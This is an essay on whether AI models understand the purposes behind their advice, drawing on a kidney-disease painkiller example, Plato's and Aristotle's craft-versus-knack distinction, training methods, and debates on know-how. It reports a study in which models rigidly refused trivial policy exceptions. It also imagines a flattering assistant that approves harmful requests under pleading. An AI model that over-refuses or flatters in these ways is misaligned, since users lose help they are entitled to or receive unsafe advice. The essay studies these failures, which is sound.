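# Whether AI systems understand the values their performance serves

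## The question and an example

The value a piece of work serves is the good the work is for, as medicine is for health. A person can do the work well without understanding that good, much as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing why the dough has to rest. Philosophers have argued about this in people since Plato, who contrasted doctors who know why their treatments work with doctors who have only learned what usually helps. The same question now arises for large language models, the AI systems that produce text. They answer people's medical questions, often well, but it is not obvious what would justify the further claim that they understand what the answers are for.

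### The kidney patient

Suppose a person with chronic kidney disease has a sore back and asks an AI medical assistant about taking ibuprofen. The assistant advises against it and suggests paracetamol (called acetaminophen in the United States). This is good advice. Ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), and *Pain medication for people with chronic kidney disease*, a patient guide from the charity Kidney Care UK, recommends avoiding NSAIDs and taking paracetamol in standard doses.

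NSAIDs reduce the body's production of prostaglandins, as West Midlands Palliative Care's *Pain Management in Renal Failure* explains. Prostaglandins promote inflammation, which is why the drugs help a sore back, but they also help keep blood flowing through the kidneys. NSAIDs may therefore reduce this blood flow, which can damage the kidneys, especially at high doses or over a long time, according to the National Kidney Foundation's *Safe Medication Use with Chronic Kidney Disease*.

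The case changes if the patient is dying, with days left and in bad pain. The Scottish Palliative Care Guidelines' *Renal disease in the last days of life* sets comfort as the goal of care at this stage and recommends stopping unnecessary checks of blood pressure, pulse and temperature. Kidney failure would usually rule out an NSAID, but here the benefits may outweigh the risks. Macmillan Cancer Support's *Advanced Kidney Disease* (2018) advises avoiding NSAIDs early on to protect the kidneys, but allows them at the very end of life if they are needed for pain relief.

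The exception is narrow. *Conservative management for patients with chronic kidney disease refusing dialysis* discusses people who have turned down dialysis but may not be in their last days. Their treatment already aims more to relieve symptoms than to delay kidney failure, but it still excludes ibuprofen and similar drugs, partly because they can cause bleeding in the stomach and gut. An assistant therefore shouldn't conclude that ibuprofen is appropriate just because comfort now comes first. In the variant, it should stop treating the future of the kidneys as decisive and help the patient and doctors weigh the pain against the remaining risks.

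### Four things a system might grasp

There are at least four things that the assistant could have got hold of when it gives the ordinary advice:

1. The rule: no ibuprofen for people with kidney disease.
2. The goal behind the rule: keeping whatever kidney function the patient has left.
3. Why the advice serves the goal: ibuprofen can cut the blood supply to the kidneys, and paracetamol in standard doses is safe for them.
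4. Why the goal matters: losing kidney function makes a person ill and can shorten a life that the person wants to go on living.

A system that had only the rule would give the dying patient the same answer as everybody else. Its developers could add a second rule making an exception for the last days of life. This would improve its answers, but the system still wouldn't understand what either rule was for.

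Knowing the goal helps less than one might think. A system could tell every patient "this is to protect your kidneys" without knowing how ibuprofen affects the kidneys. Such a system might well fail to notice that a cold remedy contains an NSAID, a risk that Kidney Care UK warns patients about. It would also have trouble with people on dialysis who no longer produce any urine. The charity advises that NSAIDs may be safe for them, though not for long periods, because of the risk of bleeding. Someone who understands how NSAIDs do their harm can work out why the drugs may be safe for these patients, who have little or no kidney function left to lose.

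The dying patient is a different sort of exception. This patient may still have some kidney function, and ibuprofen would still threaten it, so the advice to avoid ibuprofen still serves the goal of protecting the kidneys. But a little more kidney function next month is worth nothing to someone who will not live until then. To see this, a system has to know what kidneys are *for* in a patient's life. Protecting them was only ever a means to the value served, which is the patient's health in a broad sense that includes comfort, and for this patient it no longer serves that value.

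The right answer in the variant does not prove that a system has grasped any of this. The exception appears in guidelines on the public web, so a model trained on web text may have learned it as one more rule. Better evidence would come from variants that nobody has written down, or from how a system's answers shift as one fact after another changes.

### Where rule and purpose part

Most people with kidney disease are not dying, and on ordinary questions about their care, a system that has only the rule gives the same advice as a system that has all four things. Even a thousand correct answers out of a thousand would show a hospital only that its assistant is good at such questions, not which of the two systems it has bought. The philosopher Joshua May draws a similar distinction in ethics between moral performance and moral competence: "You can perform well but not understand," he told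 the UAB Reporter (2026). A system that has only the rule can go wrong with a patient for whom the rule no longer serves its purpose, and that patient may have the most at stake in the answer.

Some evidence shows what language models do in such cases, though it comes from shops and roads, not hospitals. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) gave 303 people and a range of models six scenarios, each with a stated policy and a request that would break it by a larger or smaller amount. In one, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has asked the shopper to spend no more than $10, but the flour costs $10.01. Of the people, 92.3% bought the flour, while the models nearly always refused. People also took the size of the breach into account. 59.6% approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted radius, and 90.6% refused one 15 miles outside it. The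 models mostly refused at any distance. Each scenario had ten sizes of breach, giving 60 comparisons in total. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60, and less often than Google's Gemini models, the most flexible of the group, in 48.

When the researchers told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to reason about consequences, it still declined to buy the flour, saying that going over budget might upset the friend. The answer considered the friend's wishes but showed no sense of why the friend had set the limit, which was presumably not to save a cent by giving up a birthday cake.

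This evidence is limited because developers have since replaced these models with much stronger ones, which may do better. Also, following a rule doesn't always mean missing its purpose. A pharmacist may see that a rule does no good in a particular case and still follow it, because pharmacists who make their own exceptions will sometimes be wrong. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues weigh the same trade-off in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They write that rigidly following rules can lead to bad outcomes where the rules no longer serve their goal, but that firm rules make sense when errors are severe or when there is reason to distrust individual judgment. A count of refusals alone therefore can't show whether a system missed the rule's purpose or saw it and deferred to the rule.

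### Whose goal it is

"The goal of the advice" is ambiguous, because at least two parties have goals here and the system might make a third.

The patient has several goals. Askell and colleagues distinguish a user's immediate desires from the final goals behind them. For example, someone who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work. The kidney patient wants the back pain to stop tonight and also wants to stay off dialysis. The dying patient may want only the pain relief.

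The designer's goal may differ from the patient's. A company that feared lawsuits might train its assistant to answer every question about painkillers with "ask your doctor". Similarly, Askell and colleagues worry that a model taught always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this doesn't help the person, might come to care more about covering itself than about the person.

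The system may also have a goal of its own. A thermostat keeps a room at twenty degrees, but it is the householder who wants the room warm. Perhaps the medical assistant's advice likewise serves the patient's health, while only the people who built the assistant and the people who use it have that aim. Or perhaps training has produced something in the system that deserves to be called a goal, whether health or something that merely tends to go along with health. Anthropic hopes that training produces the intended goal. Askell and colleagues invite Claude to treat the values in their document as its own, but they also concede that their training methods are imperfect and that parts of Claude's conduct may not fit the document's description. The document is good evidence of the designer's goal, but it can't establish what goal, if any, the trained system has.

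Understanding a goal is different from having it. A historian can understand what a crusade was for without wanting to capture Jerusalem. Similarly, an assistant might understand why the dying patient's comfort matters without caring about it, though philosophers dispute whether a *value* can be understood in this way.

People often confuse this question with whether an AI system is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system, or whether it has moral status, meaning that it can be wronged. But a patient in pain is conscious and may have no idea what ibuprofen does to kidneys, and a newborn baby has moral status and understands no medicine. Some philosophers would say that understanding requires consciousness, but that connection needs an argument. Askell and colleagues leave both consciousness and moral status open for Claude, and the question about the ibuprofen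 can be answered without settling either.

### Two kinds of training

What an AI system could have understood depends partly on how it came to behave as it does. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train the model in two main ways, both of which adjust the numbers inside the function.

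In imitation training the model learns to reproduce examples. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, $D$ for a collection of texts, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ in one of those texts, and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives. Training adjusts the numbers so that, on average over the collection, the model gives as much probability as possible to the token that came next. Suppose a text runs "people with kidney disease should avoid" and the next word is "ibuprofen", treated here as one token. The penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave this word a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the writer knew the pharmacology or copied the sentence from a leaflet.

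Most imitation training happens in a stage called pretraining, on an enormous body of human text. The resulting model can continue a text but does not yet work well as an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows a large pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It correctly names George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated text about the governor of Florida, an international convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Developers next fine-tune the model with essentially the same objective on chosen demonstrations, such as questions paired with good answers.

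In reward training the model writes answers of its own, and a score takes the place of the example. A common form of the objective, here as *Equilibrate RLHF (2025)* gives it, is

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[r(x,y)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Now $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer the model produces, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward, a number that scores the answer. The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\tau$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. According to *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation (2026)*, the reference is usually the model after fine-tuning on demonstrations. The objective is to make high-scoring answers more likely without moving the model too far from the reference.

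The score often comes from a second model, called the reward model, which developers train on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give that answer the higher score. The gap between two scores predicts how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other (a gap of two points corresponds to a probability of about 88%). For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, developers can use the check as the reward. Lambert describes this method as the newest kind of training done after pretraining.

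Current language models go through both kinds of training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits the model's better behaviour to changes in its pretraining data and in the grading of its answers during reinforcement learning, the technical name for reward training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) describes pretraining followed by further training towards the values in Claude's constitution. Anthropic also employs crowd workers whose tasks include choosing between answers.

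Neither formula contains a term for the patient's health. Health influences training through the people who wrote the medical texts, the people who compared the answers, and the developers who decided which texts and comparisons to use. A model might still acquire some grasp of health, because it is hard to predict good medical writing or satisfy a careful doctor without one, but we can't tell from the formulas whether it does.

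## Craft and knack in Plato and Aristotle

Plato, who wrote in Athens in the fourth century BC, was interested in people who reliably get the result they want but can't explain how it comes about. His chief example was the public speaker. In the dialogue *Gorgias*, Plato's teacher Socrates talks with Gorgias, a famous teacher of rhetoric, and Gorgias's follower Polus. When Polus asks what craft rhetoric is, Socrates replies that it is a knack for giving people pleasure, like cookery, and not a craft.

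The Greek for craft is *techne*, meaning skill guided by knowledge of its goal and of why its methods achieve that goal. The Greek for knack is *empeiria*, meaning success from experience alone. Translators often render *techne* as "art" and *empeiria* as "experience" or "habitude", so readers can easily miss that Plato and his student Aristotle were discussing the same two concepts.

### Medicine and cookery

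Socrates begins with the difference between being healthy and seeming healthy. Many people look well to everyone except a doctor or a trainer. Doctors and trainers look after the real condition of the body, as judges and legislators should look after the soul. Each of their crafts has an impostor, which Socrates calls a form of flattery. Cookery passes for medicine, cosmetics for physical training, rhetoric for justice, and sophistry (the trade of paid teachers of argument) for legislation. Socrates says a doctor would starve to death if he had to compete with a cook before an audience of children over which foods are good for the body.

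Plato objects that cookery aims at what is pleasant and ignores what is best. He also objects that it has no account of what its ingredients and methods are, so cooks can't explain why any of them work. Later in the dialogue, he develops this second objection by comparing cooks with doctors. Doctors have investigated the nature of the person they treat and the cause of what they do, and they can give an account of each. Cooks haven't investigated what pleasure is or where it comes from, and they produce pleasant meals by remembering what usually happens.

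The two faults don't have to go together. A food chemist may know exactly why salt and fat please people, and use that knowledge without considering their health. Epoché Magazine's *Some Notes on the Ethics of Knowledge in Plato's Gorgias* (2019) raises a similar objection, that cookery could have its own knowledge of how dishes affect diners. The essay then suggests a reply for Plato. We can at least conceive of a superb chef who knows none of the chemistry and salts everything by feel, because the food only has to please. It is much harder to imagine a superb doctor who can't explain any treatment, because the state of a patient's organs doesn't depend on how things seem to anyone.

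### The doctor who learned by watching

Someone can also sincerely aim at health without being able to explain the treatment. Plato's *Laws*, a late dialogue about legislation, describes slave doctors who learned medicine by obeying and watching their masters, and who mostly treat other slaves. Such a doctor never discusses the individual complaint. He prescribes what experience suggests "as if he had exact knowledge", then hurries off to the next patient just as confidently. The free doctor traces the disorder to its origin and questions the patient and their friends. He explains what he can, and prescribes only once he has convinced the patient.

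The slave doctor does not flatter his patients, and presumably they often recover. But only the free doctor asks questions, perhaps because someone who knows why a treatment works also knows which details of a case could matter. A doctor who relies on what usually helps has little use for those details.

Plato imagines the slave doctor overhearing the free doctor lecture a patient on the nature of the body. The slave doctor would burst out laughing and say that the patient wants to get well, not to become a doctor. When asked whether the slave doctor would be right, the dialogue's main speaker says "Perhaps he would". The slave doctor has a good objection to explaining everything to patients, but not to the doctor having an explanation. A surgeon explains nothing to an unconscious patient but still needs to know anatomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Episteme and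 Techne*, the free doctor's explanations are also part of the treatment, since they win the patient's cooperation.

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates says that to tell a doctor who has the craft from one who lacks it, an examiner must question him about health and disease and find out whether what he says is true and what he does is right. He adds that nobody can check either without knowing medicine, so only another doctor can run the test. The children who judge between the doctor and the cook don't know medicine, so they have no way to discover that they are wrong to prefer the cook. People who compare two medical answers to train a language model are in much the same position, unless they are doctors.

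### The performer and the guide

In Plato's *Ion*, Socrates talks with Ion, a rhapsode (a professional performer and interpreter of Homer) who has just won first prize at a festival. Ion boasts that nobody has ever had finer things to say about Homer, but he dozes off when the talk turns to other poets. Socrates argues that if Ion spoke from craft, he could speak about all the poets, since they write about the same things as Homer, such as war and the gods. Someone who can tell which speaker is right about healthy food can also tell which speakers are wrong, and an excellent judge of one painter's work has something to say about other painters' work too. Socrates concludes that a divine power moves Ion. It reaches him from the Muse through Homer, as a magnet's pull reaches the last in a chain of iron rings.

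Ion concedes that even on Homer, others are sometimes better judges than he is. A charioteer would better judge the lines about chariot racing, and a doctor would better judge the lines about the drink given to a wounded man.

Socrates is a little quick to infer from Ion's narrowness that he has no craft. A heart surgeon may have few opinions about kidneys and still have a craft. But she would have something to say about them, since hearts and kidneys deal with the same blood, and the evidence against Ion is that he has nothing at all to say about other poets. Inferring craft from breadth is no safer. A performer who had memorised remarks on every poet would have got through Socrates's first questions easily. Language models can say plenty about poets and organs alike, but their training text contains other people's remarks on both.

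Plato's *Meno* goes further and grants that a person without knowledge may do the job perfectly. Someone who has a right opinion about the road to Larisa, but has never travelled it, will guide people there as well as someone who knows the way. Meno objects that the person who knows will always succeed, while the person with the right opinion will succeed only sometimes. Socrates replies that the second person will also always succeed as long as his opinion is right.

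Socrates prizes knowledge above true opinion because knowledge is more stable. He compares true opinions to the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which would run away unless their owner fastened them. True opinions also run away until one ties them down with "an account of the reason why", in the translation that MIT OpenCourseWare's *Text Analysis Presentation* uses. For example, a nurse who has only heard that ibuprofen is bad for the kidneys may give way when a patient insists that it never harmed his cousin. Knowing that the drug can reduce the kidneys' blood supply would help the nurse explain why the cousin's experience doesn't show that it is safe for the patient.

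Stability can't be the only difference between knowledge and true opinion, because a printed leaflet keeps its correct advice for as long as the paper lasts, yet it knows nothing. An account of the reason why also shows when to give up an opinion, as with the patient who has days to live.

### Aristotle's healer

Aristotle valued experience more than Plato did. In the first chapter of the *Metaphysics*, he describes how craft grows out of it. Many memories of the same thing add up to experience, for which the university handout *Notes on Aristotle's Metaphysics A1-2* says "pattern recognition" is probably the closest English term. An experienced healer remembers that a remedy helped Callias, Socrates and many others when they had a certain illness. Craft begins with a universal judgment, such as that the remedy helps phlegmatic people when they have a burning fever.

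A statistician could generalize from Callias to everyone like Callias without knowing why the remedy works. Aristotle says the experienced person knows *that* it works, but the person with the craft also knows *why*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that his categories are partly explanatory, because a phlegmatic constitution is part of the explanation of the fever and therefore of the cure.

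Even so, experienced people succeed more often than people who have the theory without the experience. A doctor always treats a particular person, such as Callias, and someone who knows the theory may not recognise the case in front of him. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, won't make anyone healthy, while someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome is more likely to. An AI assistant would be in the first person's position if it could explain how NSAIDs affect the kidneys but didn't know that ibuprofen is an NSAID.

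A hospital that hired the healer with the better record might therefore be choosing sensibly, but it wouldn't have found out which healer understood medicine. Aristotle suggests that the ability to teach is a sign of such understanding. He ranks master craftsmen above the labourers under them because he thinks the masters know the causes of what they do, while the labourers work from habit, much as fire burns.

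Aristotle defines craft in the *Nicomachean Ethics* as "a state of capacity to make, involving a true course of reasoning". It concerns things that might or might not come into being and that have their origin in the maker, such as a house. The same capacity with a false course of reasoning is a *lack* of craft. Aristotle's own example of a doctor fails this test, because phlegmatic and bilious constitutions belong to a theory of bodily fluids that medicine has abandoned. A doctor who reasoned from phlegm had no craft by this definition, however well the remedy worked, while the healer who merely remembered Callias did not rely on the false theory.

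### Four conditions

Between them, these texts supply four conditions for a craft:

1. A definite goal. Plato tells crafts apart by what each one accomplishes, which is health for medicine and food for farming.
2. Knowledge of what the goal consists in. Doctors have to know what health is, and so be able to recognise it, as well as which treatments people use.
3. An account of why each step serves the goal, of the kind that the slave doctor can't give.
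4. Care for the good of the thing treated. This is what Socrates finds missing in the cook.

The fourth condition is the most disputed. It can rule out cookery as a craft where the first condition can't, since pleasure is a definite goal that a cook could pursue precisely. Nawar (2021) examines Socrates's claim that crafts aim at the good of their object and so are not neutral about value. Aristotle is harder to cite in support of this condition. He remarks that in a craft, someone who errs on purpose is better than someone who errs by accident, which suggests that a doctor could poison people and still be good at medicine.

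Care need not involve warm feeling, either. A bored doctor who works only for the fee meets the condition as long as she chooses treatments by what is good for the patient. The cook doesn't meet it, because he chooses dishes by what pleases the diner. Understanding a value may take more than this, but this condition is enough to separate medicine from flattery.

### An account that guides the work

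A craftsman must work from his account, not just have one. Suppose the slave doctor memorises the free doctor's lectures. He still prescribes from habit, but after each prescription he recites the matching lecture. He now passes both halves of the test in the *Charmides*, since his words are true and his treatments are right. The lecture is his stated reason for the prescription, but his operative reason, the one that produced it, is still that this is what one gives for a fever.

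Plato seems to have seen the difference. In the *Gorgias*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a craft has an account by which it provides what it provides, and craftsmen look to their goal as they work. The entry concludes that the account "informs and guides the skilled practice". It also describes a carpenter in another dialogue who, when a weaving shuttle breaks, looks to what a shuttle is to make a new one. Someone who could only copy the broken shuttle would reproduce the break.

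Aristotle shows what such guidance might look like in a later book of the *Metaphysics*, which the entry also discusses. The doctor starts from an account of health and reasons backwards. For the patient to be healthy, his body must be in a uniform state, and that requires heat. The doctor continues until he reaches something he can do now, and then begins treatment. Without the account of health, he would have nothing to reason back from, whereas the reciting doctor could lose his account and still treat patients the same way.

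The difference shows in practice when a fact changes. If the remedy works by heating the body and the patient is already too hot, a doctor whose account guides his work will choose something else. The reciter will prescribe the usual remedy and then correctly explain why it heats people up. But he may also have memorised a lecture about patients who are too hot, so a better test is a combination of facts that none of the lectures covered.

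A good doctor doesn't have to reason from first principles about every sore throat, and most of her work may be habit. Her account can still guide that work if it shaped her habits and she reasons from it when a case doesn't fit them. Whether she must also be able to put the account into words is a separate question.

### The kidney patient again

A medical assistant might have either of two knacks, which lead to opposite mistakes. One assistant, like the slave doctor, has learned the usual advice. Like the system that had only the rule, it refuses ibuprofen to ordinary and dying patients alike. Its advice generally serves health, but it doesn't understand what health consists in and can't explain what the drug does.

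An assistant like the cook has learned what pleases. If the ordinary patient says that nothing else relieves the pain, it agrees to the ibuprofen, and the patient leaves happy but later loses kidney function. It also agrees when the dying patient asks, and there it may well be right, but by accident. A correct answer about the dying patient could therefore come from a flatterer as easily as from a system that understood the exception, so a test for understanding also has to include the ordinary patient, pleading just as hard.

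An assistant with the craft would reason back from the patient's health, much as Aristotle's doctor does. An ordinary patient's health includes working kidneys for years to come, so the assistant would choose paracetamol because ibuprofen can reduce the kidneys' blood supply. For a dying patient, it would start from comfort, so the main objection to ibuprofen would no longer apply, though the risk of bleeding would remain. It would also have reason to ask, before answering, how long the patient is likely to live, whether they are on dialysis and still pass urine, and what other medicines they take.

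The four conditions lead to the right advice only if the assistant's goal is the value served, here the patient's health as a whole, rather than a part of it that usually stands in for the rest. Someone with a perfect craft of preserving kidneys would know what kidney function is, could explain every step, and would do everything for the good of the kidneys. That person would refuse the dying patient ibuprofen and could justify the refusal by that goal.

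Plato raises a related worry elsewhere in the *Charmides*. Socrates asks whether a doctor must know when his treatment is likely to be beneficial and when it isn't, and Critias supposes that he need not. In a journal article on the passage, Knies considers three interpretations, and on one of them the doctor is unsure that the treatment will cure. But the treatment might also do exactly what the doctor intended and leave the patient no better off, as when it protects a kidney in the last week of the patient's life.

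### Ordinary craftsmen

Plato's strict standard for craft, which requires a craftsman to explain why his materials behave as they do, would exclude many of the people Greeks called craftsmen. Most potters and bakers learn by practice, and many would struggle to explain the behavior of clay or dough. Other Greeks used the word *techne* more loosely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Xenophon, who also wrote dialogues featuring Socrates, counts cooking among the crafts alongside medicine and generalship, and traces skill to diligence and training. Even Plato's own characters sometimes list cookery as a craft. Plato seems to have proposed the strict standard for the sake of argument rather than to describe how people ordinarily used the word.

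Some scholars nevertheless think that ordinary craftsmen can meet this standard. Richard Parry (1995) points to the *Apology*, Plato's version of Socrates's speech at his trial, in which Socrates grants that craftsmen know what they are doing. Parry thinks Socrates grants this because they can explain their craft, and adds that "presumably they can explain why they do what they do". His argument depends heavily on that presumption, since a potter can explain how to centre clay on the wheel without explaining why off-centre clay collapses.

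Barney (2021) argues in *Technê As a Model for Virtue in Plato* that craft gave philosophers a small-scale, well-understood model of the practical rationality that would make up virtue. If so, Plato had reason to focus on crafts at their best, and medicine was a better example than pottery. But a well-understood model presumably needs real examples, so at least some craftsmen must have met the standard. Aristotle answers this by distinguishing the master, who knows the causes, from the labourers, who can make the pots without knowing them.

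On some readings, craft involves more than knowledge of causes. In Plato's *Euthydemus*, Socrates claims that knowledge is enough for success in practice, which sounds absurd if knowledge means theory. Nawar (2017) argues that this knowledge consists at least partly in ability. Someone who could pass every written exam in carpentry but had never held a saw would lack it.

Craft doesn't require unbroken success either. Alexander of Aphrodisias, an ancient commentator on Aristotle, held that the task of medicine is to do everything possible for the patient's health, and that chance may still defeat it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with his view of carpentry, where a failure shows that the carpenter made a mistake. A patient's death therefore doesn't show that the doctor lacked the craft, and the slave doctor may lack it even when his patient recovers.

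Aristotle's remarks on precision offer the most useful answer to the complaint that Plato asks too much. Aristotle says that a carpenter and a geometer both look for the right angle, but the carpenter only so far as it is useful for the work. The encyclopedia suggests that he may therefore allow a craft to rest on a less exact grasp of its goal than a science would require. A carpenter who knows that a door will stick if the frame isn't square can give an account of why the frame must be square without knowing Euclid's geometry.

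How exact an account must be depends on the cases it has to handle. Doctors prescribed aspirin, which is also an NSAID, for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that it blocks the production of prostaglandins. They arguably had more than a knack, since they knew a good deal about pain and fever and about why a patient would want less of both. But they didn't know about the link to prostaglandins, which explains the danger to the kidneys, so they could learn of that danger only from experience. A medical assistant that advises kidney patients needs to know that link, though probably not the name of the enzyme.

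## Whether a skilled agent must be able to say why

Plato's free doctor can explain his treatments, but many skilled people can't explain their own work. The philosopher Garrett Cullity recalls in *Stupid Goodness* that when someone asked the painter J. M. W. Turner about one of his storms at sea, Turner replied that he hoped never to be out in another. He had presumably made hundreds of decisions about that canvas and had reasons for them. If we credit Turner with a craft anyway, we should hesitate to fail an AI system merely because it explains itself badly. It is also unclear how much a good explanation proves.

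### Ryle's regress

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that theories of skill since Plato had given explanation too large a part. Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacks the view that an act is intelligent only because the agent first considers a proposition (something that can be true or false) about how to do it, and then applies it. He calls people who hold this view intellectualists, and argues that if they were right, nobody could ever begin to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs one version of the argument from these premises:

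1. Whenever people do something, they use their knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition.
3. To use one's knowledge of a proposition, one has to contemplate it.
4. Contemplating a proposition is itself something that one does.

If a doctor's knowledge of how to prescribe is knowledge of a proposition, as the intellectualist claims, she has to contemplate that proposition in order to write a prescription. But contemplating is also something she does, so she first has to know and contemplate a second proposition, about how to contemplate the first. The same is true of the second proposition and every one after it, so she never writes the prescription. Ryle compares the intellectualist's world to one where everybody hopes to borrow money and nobody has any to lend. He blames the regress on the claim that knowing how consists in knowing a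 proposition.

Ryle's chess example doesn't depend on the regress. A strong player tells a weak opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent can recite them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. A further maxim about when to use the others wouldn't help, because he could misapply that one too.

Ryle still distinguishes skill from a mere knack. He contrasts drill, which can teach a seal a circus trick, with training, which teaches a recruit to notice and correct his own mistakes. He also holds that one can always state the reasons for what a skilled person does, "in principle, if not in practice", though the skilled person need not be the one who states them.

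### Knowledge without words

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended intellectualism in 2001. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they accept that people use know-how whenever they act intentionally, but not when they act unintentionally. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, while a clumsy person who trips does not. Contemplating a proposition is often unintentional too. A driver who brakes at a red light doesn't set out to contemplate that the light is red. If the contemplation is unintentional, it needs no know-how of its own, and the regress stops. It also isn't clear that people have to contemplate what they know to use it. The philosopher Carl Ginet pointed out that people leave a room by turning the doorknob without formulating the thought that this opens the door.

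Ryle's defenders have since revived the regress argument by dropping the word "intentional" from it. A driver who remembers to check the blind spot acts intelligently without having intended to remember. If bringing the right fact to mind at the right moment takes know-how, the intellectualist has to explain that know-how by a further fact. The intellectualist can reply that if using a fact always takes a further act, then using a skill does too, so Ryle's account also faces a regress.

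Stanley and Williamson hold that knowing how to swim is knowing, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for oneself to swim. An obvious objection is that a non-swimmer can learn this fact by watching an instructor point at somebody in the pool, and still be unable to swim. They reply that the swimmer must grasp the fact in a distinctively practical way. Critics find this obscure, or suspect that this practical grasp is itself know-how.

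In *Skill* (2017), Stanley and Williamson describe skill as a disposition to form the knowledge that guides an action when that knowledge is needed. An expert tennis player watches the server's movements and comes to know that the ball will land *there*. She may be able to specify the spot only by pointing, and she needs new knowledge for the next serve. So they agree with Ryle that a skilled person may be unable to put the skill into words, although they disagree with him about what skill is.

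### Dreyfus and McDowell

Hubert Dreyfus went further and denied that experts act on reasons at all. He granted that beginners follow rules, but he compared those rules to training wheels, which come off once someone has learned to ride. He thought it silly to suppose that experts still follow the rules without noticing. His favourite example was lightning chess, in which, as *Troubles with anti-intellectualism* describes his view, a player has no time to analyse the position. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World*, a review of a book on his debate with the philosopher John McDowell, Dreyfus concluded that experts will generally be unable to give reasons for their actions.

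In an abstract reproduced on PhilArchive, McDowell holds that our rational capacities already inform what we perceive and intentionally do. On this view, a chess master sees directly that her bishop is threatened, without first working it out from the carved shapes, and she couldn't see this without the concepts of chess. McDowell agrees with Dreyfus that experts often act without reflecting, but he rejects the idea that reason is detached from particular situations and can apply to them only through general rules.

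The disagreement seems to be more about what counts as a reason than about what experts experience. Stanley and Williamson accuse Dreyfus of a fallacy: he infers that no reason guides the expert because no general rule does, which follows only if every reason is a general rule. "Her knight is about to take my queen" is a good reason for a move, even though it may hold for only one move in one game. Montero (2011), in *Intuitions without concepts lose the game*, likewise argues that even the intuitive side of chess is rational throughout.

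Dreyfus could still be right about what experts can *say*. In *Automaticity, control, and the perils of distraction*, Bermúdez examines expertise-induced amnesia, in which experts remember little of what they have just done, and expert confabulation, in which they sincerely give a false account of it. He thinks the evidence refutes some versions of intellectualism and supports another. Either way, a player may move for a good reason and afterwards report a different reason or no reason at all.

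### Annas on practical expertise

Julia Annas takes a position between Plato and Dreyfus. In "Practical Expertise", a chapter of Bengson and Moffett's *Knowing How* (2011), she compares her drive to the university car park with a skilled pianist's playing. Neither needs conscious deliberation, but the driver's routine, unlike the pianist's expertise, has become detached from her thinking. A driver on autopilot may turn up at an entrance she knows is closed, while a pianist who decides to play the first movement more romantically than usual plays it that way.

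Annas thinks that acquiring expertise takes a "drive to aspire" as well as a teacher. The learner has to understand what matters in the teacher's performance, make the skill her own, and keep trying to improve. A piano student who merely copies her teacher ends up impersonating the teacher, including the teacher's mannerisms. The learner therefore needs to know the reasons for what the teacher does. An apprentice plumber who knows only that the pipe goes this way can't tell which parts of the job to repeat in a different house.

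Once the plumber is an expert, she no longer rehearses those reasons, and this is how Annas explains the speed that impressed Dreyfus. But she can still draw on them when she meets a difficult problem or has to teach somebody. Annas concludes that expertise involves some ability to explain. If a plumber can say nothing about how she fixed the leak, we begin to doubt that she knows what she is doing.

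Annas replies that many people who perform well but can't explain what they do, such as a gardener who grows perfect roses, have natural talent or a mastery of technique rather than expertise in her sense. This risks making it true by definition that experts can give reasons, since one could reclassify any expert who can't as merely talented. But Annas means only the kind of skill that ancient philosophers compared with virtue. The demand for reasons is easier to defend for that kind of skill, because someone who gives money merely out of routine will go on giving it to a friend who is drinking himself to death.

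### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck Finn travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that he ought to turn Jim in. When two armed men come looking for runaways, he lies to protect Jim, and then feels that he has done wrong. Nomy Arpaly discusses such cases in her 2003 book *Unprincipled Virtue* and calls them "inverse akrasia". Akrasia is acting against one's own better judgment, and Huck's is inverse because he acts better than he thinks he should.

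Huck is a harder case than Turner because Turner had no explanation to offer, whereas Huck would wrongly explain that he was too weak to do his duty. If Jim's plight moved him, he acted for a good reason, but he can't endorse that reason, and an examiner who graded his stated reason would fail him.

Perhaps Huck only felt a tug of sympathy, which he obeyed much as one gives in to an itch. Cullity thinks that more was going on. Jim's situation presented itself to Huck as one that called for help, even though Huck would have denied that it did. On Cullity's account, responding to a reason takes three things:

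1. The agent is sensitive to the fact that provides the reason.
2. Because of this, it seems to the agent that there is a reason to act.
3. This sensitivity and this impression guide the action, and do so by more than luck.

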